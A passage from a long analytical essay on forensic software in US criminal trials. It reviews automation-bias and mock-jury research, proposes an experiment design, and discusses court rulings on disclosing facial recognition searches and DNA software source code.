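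That comparison is shaky, however. The candidates were all white in the task with scores and all Black in the task with biographies, and most participants were white. People generally find faces of another race harder to compare, so participants may have relied more on the biographies for that reason. Participants also paid poor attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on six simple statements about what they had seen.

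Better evidence of automation bias comes from working fingerprint examiners. In a 2012 study that Stewart and Kukucka describe, Itiel Dror and colleagues ran real database searches but shuffled the results before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

### How DNA analysts work with the software

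DNA analysts can't check a likelihood ratio by looking at two pictures. *Is your accuser me, or is it the software?* (Pullen-Blasnik, Eyal and Weissenbach, 2023) examines how they treat the software that calculates it. The researchers interviewed ten analysts at a large city laboratory that used STRmix, interviewed a defence lawyer, and read ten court opinions.

Many of the analysts described STRmix as just a tool, like a calculator, and insisted that they made the final decision. But they also said they couldn't complete most cases without it. Before the laboratory had STRmix, an analyst who thought a suspect's DNA wasn't in a mixture would exclude him. Now analysts run the comparison anyway and report whatever the likelihood ratio supports.

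Analysts also use the program to settle disagreements with colleagues. "Someone can't get offended when you disagree because STRmix said it," one analyst explained. This probably makes the laboratory more pleasant to work in, but a colleague's objection could be correct, and the program's result depends partly on settings that the analysts chose.

When a result looks wrong to analysts, they may run the program again, copy more of the DNA or reconsider the number of contributors. One analyst could see that a single person had left most of the DNA in a sample, but the program couldn't find that person. The analyst changed the program's starting assumption from equal shares to 90 and 10 per cent rather than rely on their own reading, and the analysis then worked. Another analyst said that guidelines had changed in about 2012, and that without statistical support they would have to call a mixture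 inconclusive.

The analyst may well have been right about that sample, and a program that searches by trial and error sometimes needs a better starting point. The expectations the analysts described were also about the make-up of the mixture, not the suspect's guilt. But if they investigate only surprising results, they will miss mistakes that fit their expectations. And once they have adjusted the program until its results match their view, those results no longer independently confirm it.

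In court, one analyst speaks for the whole laboratory, although several people have usually worked on the sample. The analysts presented themselves as neutral scientists who report the data, and one made a point of telling courts that the final decision was theirs, not the software's. Some were evidently nervous about explaining the ratio. The defence lawyer remembered a normally personable analyst who was so afraid of misstating it that she "read the same script 20 times".

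These interviews are good evidence of how analysts at one laboratory talk about their work. They can't show how often the analysts defer to a wrong result, because nobody knew which results were wrong.

### What may not carry over to jurors

Jurors never use the software, so they don't get the experience that affects trust in most of these experiments. Carragher and Hancock found that poor software didn't make people less accurate, even when they hadn't been warned about it, presumably because they could see that some of its answers were wrong. Jurors can check whether two photographs match, though not very reliably, but they can't check a chart of faint DNA peaks. They also have no DNA estimate of their own to prefer over the program's. Both differences should make jurors defer to the software more than the participants did.

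In a trial, the opposing side also looks for mistakes. If jurors react like the participants in the 2015 studies, hearing about a past error could damage their trust in a program far more than it should. A company that publishes its coding faults, as STRmix's makers do, might then seem less reliable to jurors than one that publishes nothing. But those participants had seen the model make mistakes firsthand, and a lawyer's account of an old fault may have much less effect.

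Jurors usually hear the evidence from a human expert, so they decide whether to believe a person who used a machine. In most of the psychological research, people choose between a person and a machine instead. Jurors may also take the judge's decision to allow the testimony as a sign that the method works.

It is also unclear which way deliberation would push jurors. Averaging many people's separate judgments of faces can be more accurate than relying on the best individual, because their mistakes partly cancel out. But jurors have all heard the same expert, so they may all make the same mistake unless one of them notices a problem and persuades the rest. Mock-jury experiments on software evidence can test some of these differences directly.

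### Deference that jurors can't see

Software can mislead jurors even if they would never defer to it. If Robert Williams had gone on trial in Detroit, a jury might have heard that a security contractor had picked out his photograph without hearing that the contractor already knew about the facial recognition match.

Suppose a facial recognition match has a likelihood ratio of 20, and an examiner who doesn't know about the match forms an opinion that also has a ratio of 20. If the two are independent, their combined ratio is 400. With prior odds of 1 to 100, the posterior odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. If the examiner instead agrees with whatever the software finds, the opinion adds nothing, so the ratio stays at 20 and the probability is only about 17 per cent. Jurors who hear a confident examiner can't tell these situations apart unless someone explains how the examiner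 reached the opinion.

An examiner who never sees the software's answer may still not be a fully independent check on it. Carragher and Hancock found that people tended to struggle with the same pairs of faces that were difficult for the software, especially when both photographs showed the same person. A human check is therefore least reliable on the pairs where the software most needs checking.

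Other evidence can also influence an examiner's opinion. If an examiner favours a candidate partly because of the candidate's criminal record, and jurors also learn about the record, they will count it twice. Stewart and Kukucka warn that jurors are likely to assume the opinion came entirely from the examiner's expertise. Examiners often have little expertise, too. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report which found that only 5 per cent of FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training in it.

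One remedy is for examiners to record their own judgment before they see any scores or personal details, and to document any later change. Stewart and Kukucka also suggest shuffling the candidates, adding some known to be innocent, and having a second examiner check the result without knowing the first examiner's answer. Even with these precautions, examiners would still know that a computer selected the candidates. DNA analysts can't follow the precautions fully because they can't interpret the mixture without the software, but they could write down what they expect before running it and record every run.

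## Do mock jurors defer to algorithmic forensic evidence?

Hardly anyone has tested whether jurors defer to forensic software. In the main experiment so far, adding a bullet-matching program to a firearms examiner's testimony made no detectable difference to how mock jurors saw the case. Related studies suggest that jurors pay much less attention to a method's reliability than to whether the witness reports a match, how familiar the method is and how experienced the witness seems. Such jurors could trust an unreliable program far too much even if computers don't especially impress them.

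### A bullet-matching program in a robbery trial

Rogers and Vanderplas wanted to know how jurors would react to the program that scores pairs of bullets from 0 to 1. They adapted a fictional case in which someone fires a shot during an attempted convenience store robbery. Police find a gun in a car during a traffic stop, and a firearms examiner compares a bullet from the store with bullets test-fired from the gun. Nothing else links the defendant, Richard Cole, to the crime scene.

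The researchers recruited Americans online, aiming for a sample that resembled the population in age, race and gender. Of the 591 who finished, they kept the 569 who passed two attention checks. Each participant read one of twelve versions of the testimony, in a 3 × 2 × 2 design. The versions differed in the examiner's conclusion (the bullets matched, they didn't, or the comparison was inconclusive), in whether the examiner had also used the program, and in whether the testimony came with pictures.

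In the versions with the program, the examiner gave the same testimony as in the others, then reported the program's score, which always supported the examiner's conclusion. A second expert, who had worked on the program, described how it operated and what its limitations were. Companies that made DNA software sent similar witnesses when the software was still new to courts.

| Examiner's conclusion | Participants | Voted to convict |
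|---|---|---|
| The bullets did not match (elimination) | 196 | 10 (5%) |
| Inconclusive | 191 | 13 (7%) |
| The bullets matched (identification) | 182 | 112 (62%) |

The examiner's conclusion clearly mattered, as it should. The people who acquitted Cole despite a match still thought it 76 per cent likely, on average, that the gun had fired the shot. They thought it only 60 per cent likely that Cole had committed the crime, evidently because someone else could have pulled the trigger.

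The program made no detectable difference to how reliable, credible or scientific people considered the evidence, and their estimates of Cole's guilt looked much the same with and without the program. People didn't seem to mistake its score for a probability. When the comparison was inconclusive, the score was 0.34, but their estimates showed no sign of bunching around 34 per cent.

The program may have slightly reduced trust. People who read about it were a little more likely to call firearms evidence in general "moderately reliable" and a little less likely to call it "extremely reliable". But these patterns come from looking at charts and could easily be due to chance.

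People also found the program harder to follow. Of the 259 who read about it, 61 per cent rated their understanding of its method at 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 81 per cent for the examiner's own comparison. The researchers suspect that some people stop trying when an explanation sounds mathematical, even if it isn't very technical. People can also misjudge their own understanding, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

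### Why the result can't rule out deference

On a seven-point scale, 508 of the 569 participants (89 per cent) put the reliability of the examiner's comparison in the top two categories. The ratings were so high that they might not have shown an increase in trust even if the program had caused one. Rogers and Vanderplas compare this to an exam with a class average of 95, which can't separate students who have mastered the subject from those who have only partly mastered it.

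Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich reported in *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony* that most mock jurors considered a firearms examiner's unchallenged testimony sufficient to convict.

High ratings can't explain everything, though, because a conviction rate of 62 per cent leaves plenty of room for an increase. Only 182 people read that the bullets matched, 75 of them with the program and 107 without it. With groups that small, the program would have had to change the conviction rate by about 14 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. The experiment would probably have missed an effect of five or ten points, which would matter a great deal in real trials.

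An even bigger problem is that the program always agreed with the examiner. Suppose one juror ignores the program completely, and another would believe it over any human. When the examiner declares a match and the program confirms it, both convict. The experiment could have distinguished these jurors only if the program and the examiner had sometimes disagreed.

It is also unclear how much the program's agreement *should* have mattered. The program and the examiner look at the same scratches, so the same scratches may mislead both. A juror who realised this could reasonably treat the score as slight confirmation. If the program really had no effect, jurors may have ignored it, already trusted the examiner completely, or weighed it sensibly.

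The versions with the program also had a second expert witness, so if they had produced more convictions, either the software or the extra witness could have been the reason. The researchers also suspect that some participants couldn't tell which side a witness was testifying for.

The researchers suggest giving jurors more reasons for doubt in future experiments, such as tougher cross-examination about error rates and examples of wrongful convictions. Their follow-up study instead looked for a measure that could detect the program's influence in a later experiment. It compared rating scales with other measures of belief, including verdicts, probabilities and how much people would bet on their opinion of Cole's guilt.

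### Strong and weak results from the same program

Experiments with fingerprints suggest that jurors mostly ignore how strong a program's results are, which they would not do if they deferred to it. In *Comparing Categorical and Probabilistic Fingerprint Evidence*, Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich (2018) gave mock jurors results from FRStat, a program that calculates likelihood ratios for fingerprints. The ratios ranged from 10 to 100,000, but Rogers and Vanderplas report that the size of the ratio made no significant difference to how likely people thought it was that the defendant had left the prints.

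The size of the likelihood ratio should have made a large difference. If the other evidence leaves prior odds of 1 to 100, a ratio of 10 raises the probability to about 9 per cent, and a ratio of 100,000 raises it to 99.9 per cent. Jurors trust the program's weakest results too much if they treat both ratios as nearly conclusive, and give its strongest results far too little weight if they treat both as a mild hint.

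In a master's thesis, *How the Expression of DNA Evidence Affects Jurors' Interpretation of Probabilistic Fingerprint Evidence*, Arthurs (2011) found a similar result with an earlier program from Britain's Forensic Science Service, which calculates a likelihood ratio with an examiner's help. Mock jurors read about a murder case with fingerprint evidence of varying strength. They generally gave the evidence the same weight regardless of its strength, and in some cases they underrated it. A DNA match made the rest of the case look stronger to them, but the fingerprint evidence did not.

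This may have nothing to do with software, because people struggle with match statistics wherever they come from. In Koehler's 2001 experiments on DNA, some participants had to work out how many people in a population of 500,000 would match. Only 61 per cent of those given the statistic as a frequency got it right, compared with 42 per cent of those given it as a probability. To find out whether a program makes jurors less attentive to the number, researchers would have to give some jurors a likelihood ratio from the program and others the same ratio as an examiner's own estimate.

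Changing the wording may not help much. The robbery case that Rogers and Vanderplas used comes from an earlier experiment on how firearms examiners phrase their conclusions. According to CSAFE, a research centre for forensic statistics, examiners could describe a match more cautiously without losing credibility or convictions. This helps examiners who want to be honest about their uncertainty, but it also suggests that jurors hear "match" and miss the qualification. They might also miss the word "weak" when a program reports weak support.

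### Unfamiliar methods and experienced witnesses

Mock jurors distinguish between forensic methods. Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, gave 897 people a written trial about a convenience store robbery. The only evidence linking the defendant to the crime was either a fingerprint or a voice comparison, a technique few participants would have known. The odds of a guilty vote were about seven times higher with the fingerprint. At that ratio, if 25 per cent of people convicted on the voice comparison, about 70 per cent would convict on the fingerprint.

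This counts against the idea that any new forensic technique will impress a jury. But it doesn't show that people distrust software, because the participants may have been more used to fingerprints. They may also have been right to consider voice evidence weaker. Garrett and colleagues are concerned that, as methods improve, jurors may trust a new technique less than an old one even when the new one makes fewer errors.

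Bullet-matching programs could meet this kind of resistance at first. Probabilistic genotyping might largely avoid it, because jurors already trust DNA evidence and may hardly notice that a program produced the number.

Koehler, Schweitzer and colleagues (2016), in *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness*, came closer to testing whether technology itself is persuasive. They ran an online experiment, then a realistic jury simulation with actual jurors and other people eligible to serve. Both tested whether three factors affected how strong people thought forensic evidence was: the examiner's background and experience, the sophistication of the technology, and whether the method had been scientifically tested.

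Sophisticated technology made no difference. The examiner's background had a strong and consistent effect. Scientific testing had some effect online, but none in the realistic simulation.

The finding about technology should reassure anyone who fears that jurors trust machines too readily. The finding about testing is more worrying, because jurors who are impressed by an examiner's long career and indifferent to testing will judge software poorly. Twenty years of comparing bullets by eye is little evidence that a program's score is right, and a newly trained analyst can run an excellent program.

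It is less clear that an examiner's experience changes verdicts. The National Institute of Justice describes a similar experiment by Schweitzer in which the scientist's experience influenced jurors more than the method's validation did, but did not seem to affect whether the mock juries convicted.

How well an expert witness explains the evidence may matter more than the witness's credentials. *The Message or the Messenger* reports three mock-jury studies with a total of 1,853 participants, who read about the trial of a patrol officer for the murder of a college student. A DNA expert testified to a match with the officer. The paper concludes that participants' satisfaction with the expert's explanation was the only consistent predictor of how expert the witness seemed to them, and through that, of their verdicts.

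If so, the bullet-matching program is at a disadvantage, because people found it harder to understand than the examiner's own comparison. A witness who explains the program well could remove that disadvantage without making the program more accurate.

### Facial recognition and experts who use AI

Published mock-jury experiments on facial recognition or probabilistic genotyping are hard to find, if any exist. Police and laboratories already rely on both, so this gap matters more than the lack of a second bullet-matching study.

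The closest comparison of human and software evidence comes from a study of professionals rather than jurors. In late 2022, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues surveyed 1,019 people with experience in policing or the law for *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms* (2025). In one experiment, respondents made decisions about warrants in cases involving facial recognition. They relied on the algorithm more than on an eyewitness or an anonymous informant, although as a group they said they were sceptical of algorithms.

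This trust may be reasonable. Eyewitnesses often pick the wrong person, so a good algorithm may deserve more weight than they do. A warrant also requires much less certainty than a conviction, and it should lead to further investigation. When deciding on a sentence, however, the respondents relied on an algorithm about as much as on a judge, and less than on a prosecutor or an experienced probation officer.

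These professionals' actions differed from what they said, which is a problem for mock-jury research because it depends heavily on ratings. Someone who tells a researcher that facial recognition is unreliable may still act on it, and the reverse is also possible, so surveys of the public are weak evidence about trials. Biometric Update's *Different responses worldwide to facial recognition in criminal justice report suggests* describes a survey in which Americans were more willing than other respondents to accept a conviction based on facial recognition alone. They were answering a hypothetical question, without seeing a photograph or hearing a defence lawyer.

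Two student projects have taken up questions that earlier studies left open. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jury Decision Making*, Sanford (2025) planned to give students at a Texas university a trial in which the main evidence was an eyewitness, a facial recognition match or some other physical evidence, and to ask them how much they trusted technology. That would be a useful first comparison, but the abstract describes only the plan.

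The other project, *Hypothetical Courtroom* (2026), was a student's conference talk at the University of Lynchburg, not a published paper. Participants judged a psychopathic defendant and an expert witness, then learned that the expert had used AI. Any change in confidence afterward is hard to interpret, because people may react to any late revelation. A better design would include a comparison group that learns, equally late, that the expert had relied on a colleague.

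In some other experiments, software advises people on guilt itself. The participants in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* used witness statements and an AI system's help to estimate how likely several defendants were to be guilty. People may react differently to software that analyses a bloodstain.

### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would give mock jurors the same conclusion from an examiner, from software or from both, and vary how reliable each is. It would also need cases where the two disagree.

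Suppose the question is whether the defendant's gun fired a bullet. Without any forensic evidence, jurors think this is 20 per cent likely, or odds of 1 to 4. The researchers tell them that the examiner or the program gives the right answer in 90 per cent of tests, both when the bullets come from the same gun and when they don't. A reported match then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. Other jurors hear that the figure is 99 per cent, which makes the ratio 99. Bayes' rule gives the probability that jurors should reach in each version:

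| What jurors hear | Right 90% of the time | Right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No forensic evidence | 20% | 20% |
| A match from the examiner alone | 69% | 96% |
| A match from the software alone | 69% | 96% |
| A match from both, working independently | 95% | 99.96% |
| A match from both, but the examiner copied the software | 69% | 96% |
| A match from one and an exclusion from the other, working independently | 20% | 20% |

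The second and third rows would show whether people trust software more than a human examiner with the same record. If people went to 69 per cent for the examiner and 90 per cent for the software, they would be over-trusting the software in particular. If they went to 90 per cent for both, the problem would be too much trust in forensic evidence generally, and replacing software with people wouldn't solve it.

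Comparing the two columns would show whether jurors pay attention to reliability. If jurors responded to the difference between 90 and 99 per cent for an examiner but ignored it for a program, that would be good evidence of automation bias, even if they trusted the two equally on average.

Comparing the two rows in which the examiner and the software agree would show whether jurors notice when an examiner has only copied the program's result. Jurors who went to 95 per cent in both rows would be treating the copied result as a second piece of evidence.

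The last row is the best test of deference. An exclusion from a source that is right 90 per cent of the time has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one-ninth, which cancels the other source's ratio of 9. Jurors should therefore keep their starting estimate, whichever source reported the match. If their estimate was 40 per cent when the software reported the match and 10 per cent when the examiner did, they would be giving more weight to the software. This comparison would work even if people were bad at using probabilities or reluctant to give extreme answers, because those habits should affect both versions about equally.

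The same witness would have to testify in every version. If a senior scientist presented the software's result and a junior examiner presented the human one, any difference in jurors' trust might reflect the witnesses' experience. In the software-only version, the witness should explain how the program works and offer no personal opinion about the bullets. Jurors should also answer a question about the accuracy figure, so that the researchers can separate those who ignored it from those who never took it in.

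The experiment would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two conviction rates near 50 per cent. Testing three sources (examiner, software and both in agreement) at two levels of reliability would therefore require over 2,300 people, and adding cases where the examiner and software disagree would require more. Researchers could feasibly recruit that many online. For *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) recruited more than 1,700 Japanese participants for each of two experiments on whether people follow a judge or AI when choosing a sentence. Group deliberation would cost far more, so researchers might use it only for the versions where individuals had made the clearest mistakes.

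Language models can't replace the human participants, because checking their predictions about software evidence would require human responses to it. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* (Harrington and Stillwell, 2026), three models from 2025 predicted people's ratings of incriminating evidence less accurately than guessing the average rating would have. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), simulated juries reproduced some known findings, such as the persistence of first impressions, but there is not yet a finding about disagreements between examiners and software for them to reproduce.

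Even this experiment would apply only to trials in which jurors learn that software was involved. *Witness-Washing* (2025), a law review article, describes how police can present the result of a facial recognition search as a human identification. The experiment should therefore include another group of jurors, who hear only from a person who picked out the defendant's photograph and aren't told that a program had selected him first. Comparing this group with jurors who know about the search would show whether hiding the software makes a conviction more likely.

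## What can the defence learn about the software, and when will a court keep its results out?

If a program chose the photograph that a witness later picked out, the defendant's lawyer, like the jurors, may not know it. To keep a program's results out of a trial, the lawyer has to discover that police used it, learn how it works, hire an expert who can explain its weaknesses, and convince a judge that those weaknesses matter. American courts disagree most about how much the software's vendor must reveal.

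### Finding out that police used a program

Defence lawyers usually know when DNA software was used, because the laboratory reports the likelihood ratio the software calculated. Facial recognition, however, mostly gives police a lead. At trial the prosecution relies on a witness who identified the suspect afterwards, and it may never mention the search.

Lesley (2026), in *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*, written for the campaign group EPIC, reports that no national standard requires police to disclose facial recognition searches. Officers sometimes write only that they identified someone through "investigative means". Courts have called requests to find out whether police ran a search "too speculative" and rejected them, but a defendant probably has to speculate when only the police know the answer.

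Since *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors have had to give the defence any favourable evidence important enough to affect the outcome, but this doesn't always help. Police in Florida used facial recognition to identify Willie Lynch as a suspected drug dealer, and didn't tell him that the system had given the match only one star for confidence. According to Lesley, a Florida court found no violation because Lynch had not shown a reasonable probability that the missing documents would have changed the result. Defendants can rarely show this without seeing the photographs of the other possible matches.

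### Arteaga's thirteen requests

In November 2019 a gunman robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey. A state intelligence centre searched for his face without success and offered to try again with a better image. Detectives instead sent the video to the New York Police Department, where a detective captured a still, ran a search and suggested Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two employees then picked Arteaga from sets of six photographs. One was the woman the gunman had robbed. The other had not been there during the robbery but thought the man had come in earlier.

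Arteaga's lawyer asked for thirteen items, including the program's name, source code and error rates, every edited copy of the image, and the analyst's qualifications. Prosecutors supplied two of them, the matched photograph with its score and a list of the top candidates. The trial judge refused to make them hand over the rest. She reasoned that prosecutors didn't control the New York police, and that the program had only suggested a photograph. The arrest depended on the two witnesses, and prosecutors didn't plan to present the search as evidence.

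In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), the New Jersey Appellate Division, an appeals court, reversed that decision. The New York police had run the search for New Jersey's investigation, so the court counted them as part of the prosecution team. It also held that the search was relevant to the identifications. If the program had suggested the wrong man, the witnesses were choosing among six photographs that didn't include the robber. The program's other candidates might also have pointed to a different suspect.

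The search affects how much weight an identification deserves, even when the witness seems certain. Suppose a witness picks the real robber 60 per cent of the time when his photograph is shown, and picks an ordinary innocent suspect 10 per cent of the time. The identification then has a likelihood ratio of 6. If a program selected the innocent suspect because he resembles the robber, the witness might pick him 30 per cent of the time, which would reduce the ratio to 2.

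The court did not exclude the identifications, however, because it thought the flaws in the procedure were not serious enough to keep the witnesses' evidence from a jury. Arteaga had won material he could use in cross-examination.

Arteaga never received the information. On appeal, prosecutors had argued only that he should subpoena it himself. New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops' use* (2024) reports that they later said they couldn't provide it, largely because an agency in another state had made the match. By then he had been in jail for nearly four years, and he pleaded guilty so that he could go home to his children. A lawyer who heads the state public defender's forensic unit said that prosecutors were still telling defendants to get the information themselves, despite the ruling. Arteaga said that a stranger in a courthouse cell hugged him and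 told him he was going home because of the ruling.

### What New Jersey now requires

The state's highest court narrowed the ruling in June 2026. Police investigating a fatal shooting in Jersey City had shown an informant a street video. The informant recognised a man he called "Fat Daddy" and gave police the man's Instagram name. An officer ran the profile picture through facial recognition, which led to Tybear Miles. Miles's sister and a former girlfriend later identified him in images from before the shooting, but nobody identified him as the gunman.

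Miles's lawyer copied Arteaga's thirteen requests, and the trial judge granted them all. The prosecution produced four pages, which seemed to come from two searches. One ranked Miles eighth of ten candidates, while the other's top five results were all photographs of him. The state police had no record of any request in the case, so it wasn't clear who had run the searches.

In *State v. Tybear Miles*, Fasciale (2026) wrote for a unanimous court and rejected any fixed checklist for disclosure. Prosecutors had to identify the program, its version, its operator and the database, and provide key performance figures. They also had to disclose how they had used the program, including the original image, any edits and the resulting matches. Fasciale expected this to be the minimum in most cases. But Miles could not have the source code until he showed a "particularized need" for it, and his lawyer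 had told the court he didn't know how helpful the code would be.

In facial recognition cases, the defence would usually learn more from the edited image, the list of candidates and tests on photographs of similar quality than from the source code. Modern programs get most of their behaviour from numbers they learn in training, so the code alone may reveal little about why one face ranked above another.

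Defendants who can't afford an expert could still end up without the source code. Arteaga succeeded partly because an expert's report explained in detail why each kind of information mattered, while Miles had no such report. The basic disclosure should at least give an expert some material to examine. Fasciale left the trial judge to decide the remedy if prosecutors again say they can't obtain it.

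### Pickett and the source code of TrueAllele

Fasciale had already written the leading opinion on source code in 2021, when he was an appeals judge. In that case, two police officers in Jersey City had seen two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along his route. Ordinary DNA analysis linked him to the mask. The samples from the revolver were too poor for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software identified him as a source of the DNA on the gun.

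At the time, New Jersey courts used the *Frye* test (named after a 1923 federal case), under which a judge decides whether scientists in the relevant field generally accept a method. Mark Perlin, the co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified for two days at a hearing on TrueAllele. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code and the records of how the company had developed and tested it.

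Perlin gave several reasons for refusing. He said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that competitors could profit from his code. He also said that the method was already public, anyone could test the program online, and there were over thirty validation studies and publications. Reading all 170,000 lines of code at ten lines an hour, he argued, would take about eight and a half years. That is correct for a full-time reader, but a reviewer could concentrate on the parts that affect the likelihood ratio.

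Cybergenetics did offer to let an expert inspect the code. Its first offer was much more restrictive than the defence's proposal:

| | Cybergenetics' first offer | The defence's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | Handwritten only, and the company keeps them | Notes, extracts and screenshots for a report |
| Supervision | A company representative and constant video recording | None specified, but all material filed under seal |
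| Competitors | Barred | Barred |
| Penalty for a breach | Full liability, with an automatic $1 million fine | Civil and criminal sanctions |

The company later dropped its demand to keep the notes but left most of the other conditions in place. The defence's expert, the systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, objected that he would not be able to run the code. He also doubted that any expert would accept the liability.

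The trial judge sided with the prosecution. The New Jersey Appellate Division reversed in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) and ordered access under a suitable protective order, which restricts who may see the material and what they may do with it. The judges thought intellectual property law should stop competitors from stealing secrets and was never meant to keep relevant evidence from a defendant. The state's attorney general had conceded that disclosure wouldn't harm the prosecution.

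Defendants in New Jersey don't get source code automatically under this ruling. A judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, including any support from an expert; how specific the request is; whether an order can protect the vendor; and anything else particular to the case.

Within two weeks, prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021). One of the court's examples looks doubtful. The opinion stated that analysts had found STRmix's coding errors in 2015 after a forced release of its code. STRmix (2021) complained that briefs in the case had misdescribed its program. By the company's account, its own developers found the first fault after an odd result in Queensland. The court's other examples, a breathalyser and New York City's abandoned Forensic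 Statistical Tool, fit its argument better. The test for access has survived in any case, since Fasciale applied it to Miles.

### Can validation replace the code?

Perlin's best argument is that scientists can test a program without reading its source code, just as drivers can test a car without its blueprints. Tests on known DNA mixtures show how often a program goes wrong, which reading the code can't, but they may easily miss a rare fault.

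STRmix's first known fault affected 15 of about 17,000 calculations in South Australia. Suppose it was equally likely to affect any calculation. The chance that a validation study with n calculations would include at least one affected result is:

1 − (1 − 15/17,000)ⁿ

The chance is about 8 per cent with 100 calculations and about 59 per cent with 1,000. Even then, the scientists might not notice the fault, because it changed the likelihood ratio by about a factor of ten and nobody knows exactly what the ratio should be. A reviewer who reads the relevant code could find the mistake without waiting for a sample that triggers it.

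Validation can also be out of date. Upturn, a group that filed a brief in Pickett's case, pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used on his samples was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited. A new version may fix old faults and introduce others, so the defence needs the version number and a list of changes even if it never sees the code.

The commercial argument for secrecy is weaker than the scientific one. An Illinois court ordered STRmix's makers to let the defence review their code under a protective order, and the company went on to supply 91 American laboratories. Disclosure therefore seems unlikely to ruin a company, though one company's experience doesn't prove that it is harmless. Courts also use protective orders in lawsuits between direct competitors, who have far more to gain from each other's secrets than a defendant does.

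### The case for programs people can understand

Disclosure doesn't help much if nobody can understand what the vendor discloses. Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argue in *Interpretable algorithmic forensics* (2023) that courts should demand "glass box" programs, whose workings people can follow. They contrast these with black boxes, which are either secret or too complicated to understand.

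Garrett and Rudin argue that interpretable models have often performed as well as black boxes or better, partly because people can spot mistakes in the models and in the data. On their view, defendants don't have to choose between an accurate program and an intelligible one, though many people assume they do. Garrett and Rudin want the government to justify any use of a black box in a criminal case.

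Their argument works well for programs like the bullet-matching one, since a simple points system might do nearly as well as its many decision trees. Researchers could test both on the same bullets. The argument is less certain to hold for face recognition, where the most accurate programs use millions of learned numbers with no obvious individual meaning.

Probabilistic genotyping falls somewhere between these. The equations describe familiar biological processes, and developers have published the methods, so secrecy is a bigger obstacle than complexity. Such a program doesn't have to be secret, since EuroForMix's code is public. But even with the code, no juror could follow every random step the program takes, and an expert would still have to explain why the result is believable.

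### Who is the witness?

The Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Under *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), this right covers "testimonial" statements, roughly those that people make for use as evidence. The defence can therefore normally insist on questioning an analyst who writes a report for a prosecution.

Cross-examination can reveal that a witness saw badly, remembers wrongly or has a reason to lie. A program doesn't have these weaknesses, but it can contain false assumptions, and a lawyer can't question it about them. The closest alternative is to run it again with different settings or on samples whose contributors are known. A lawyer can also question the people who built and used the program.

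John Wakefield tried to obtain TrueAllele's source code after the program linked him to a man's death in Schenectady, New York. His lawyers argued that TrueAllele was an expert system and its code a witness against him. The trial judge rejected that argument in *The People of the State of New York -against- John Wakefield* (New York Supreme Court, Schenectady County, 2015). In 2019, an intermediate appeals court agreed with Wakefield that TrueAllele's report was testimonial, but it considered the witness to be the program's creator, Mark Perlin. Wakefield had been able to confront Perlin because he testified at the trial.

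New York's highest court upheld the conviction in *People v Wakefield* (DiFiore, 2022). It held that the trial judge had reasonably found, after a *Frye* hearing, that TrueAllele was generally accepted. New York Appellate Digest (2022) explains that the defence was not entitled to the source code, either for that hearing or for confronting witnesses.

A concurring opinion suggested that judges in future cases could order access to the source code under a protective order. It also objected to letting a state forensic subcommittee's approval replace the court's own review. According to *Appellate Report*, the concurrence considered the source code testimonial and the refusal to disclose it a confrontation violation, but a harmless one because the other evidence was overwhelming. Wakefield's lawyer raised the confrontation question with the US Supreme Court in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*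 (Hug, 2022), but the Court did not take the case.

Courts in neighbouring states reached opposite results on the same program. The New York judges asked whether scientists accepted TrueAllele, which published studies could show. The New Jersey judges thought a court couldn't judge the program's reliability until someone independent had checked that the code did what the studies described. Wakefield also got to question Perlin, which is more than most defendants get. In a typical STRmix case, the witness is a local analyst who has never seen the code.

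### The people behind the result

Confrontation rights are more useful against the people who prepare and enter the data. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the analyst who had tested suspected drugs no longer worked at the laboratory. A colleague who hadn't tested them read her notes and told the jury that, in his opinion, the samples were illegal drugs. The Supreme Court held that her statements supported his opinion only if they were true, so he had in effect presented them to the jury as true. It left Arizona's courts to decide whether her notes were testimonial.

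Lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on an absent colleague's testimonial report without describing it to the jury. Most appear to forbid this, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), written by the judge who chairs the committee that drafts federal evidence rules. The committee expects the Supreme Court to settle the matter.

This could change how laboratories present software results. Suppose one analyst decides that a mixture came from two people, another runs the program, and a third testifies. The number of contributors can greatly change the result, as in the California drug case, so the defence would want to question whoever chose that number. But courts have generally held that data a machine produces by itself are not a person's statement, so the right to confront witnesses may cover the settings an analyst chose but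 not the program's calculation.

### When judges exclude the result

Federal judges review expert evidence under Rule 702. The party offering it has to show that, more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

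Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges commonly ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong results and how widely experts accept it. This test is broader than *Frye*'s, but a widely accepted method will often pass both.

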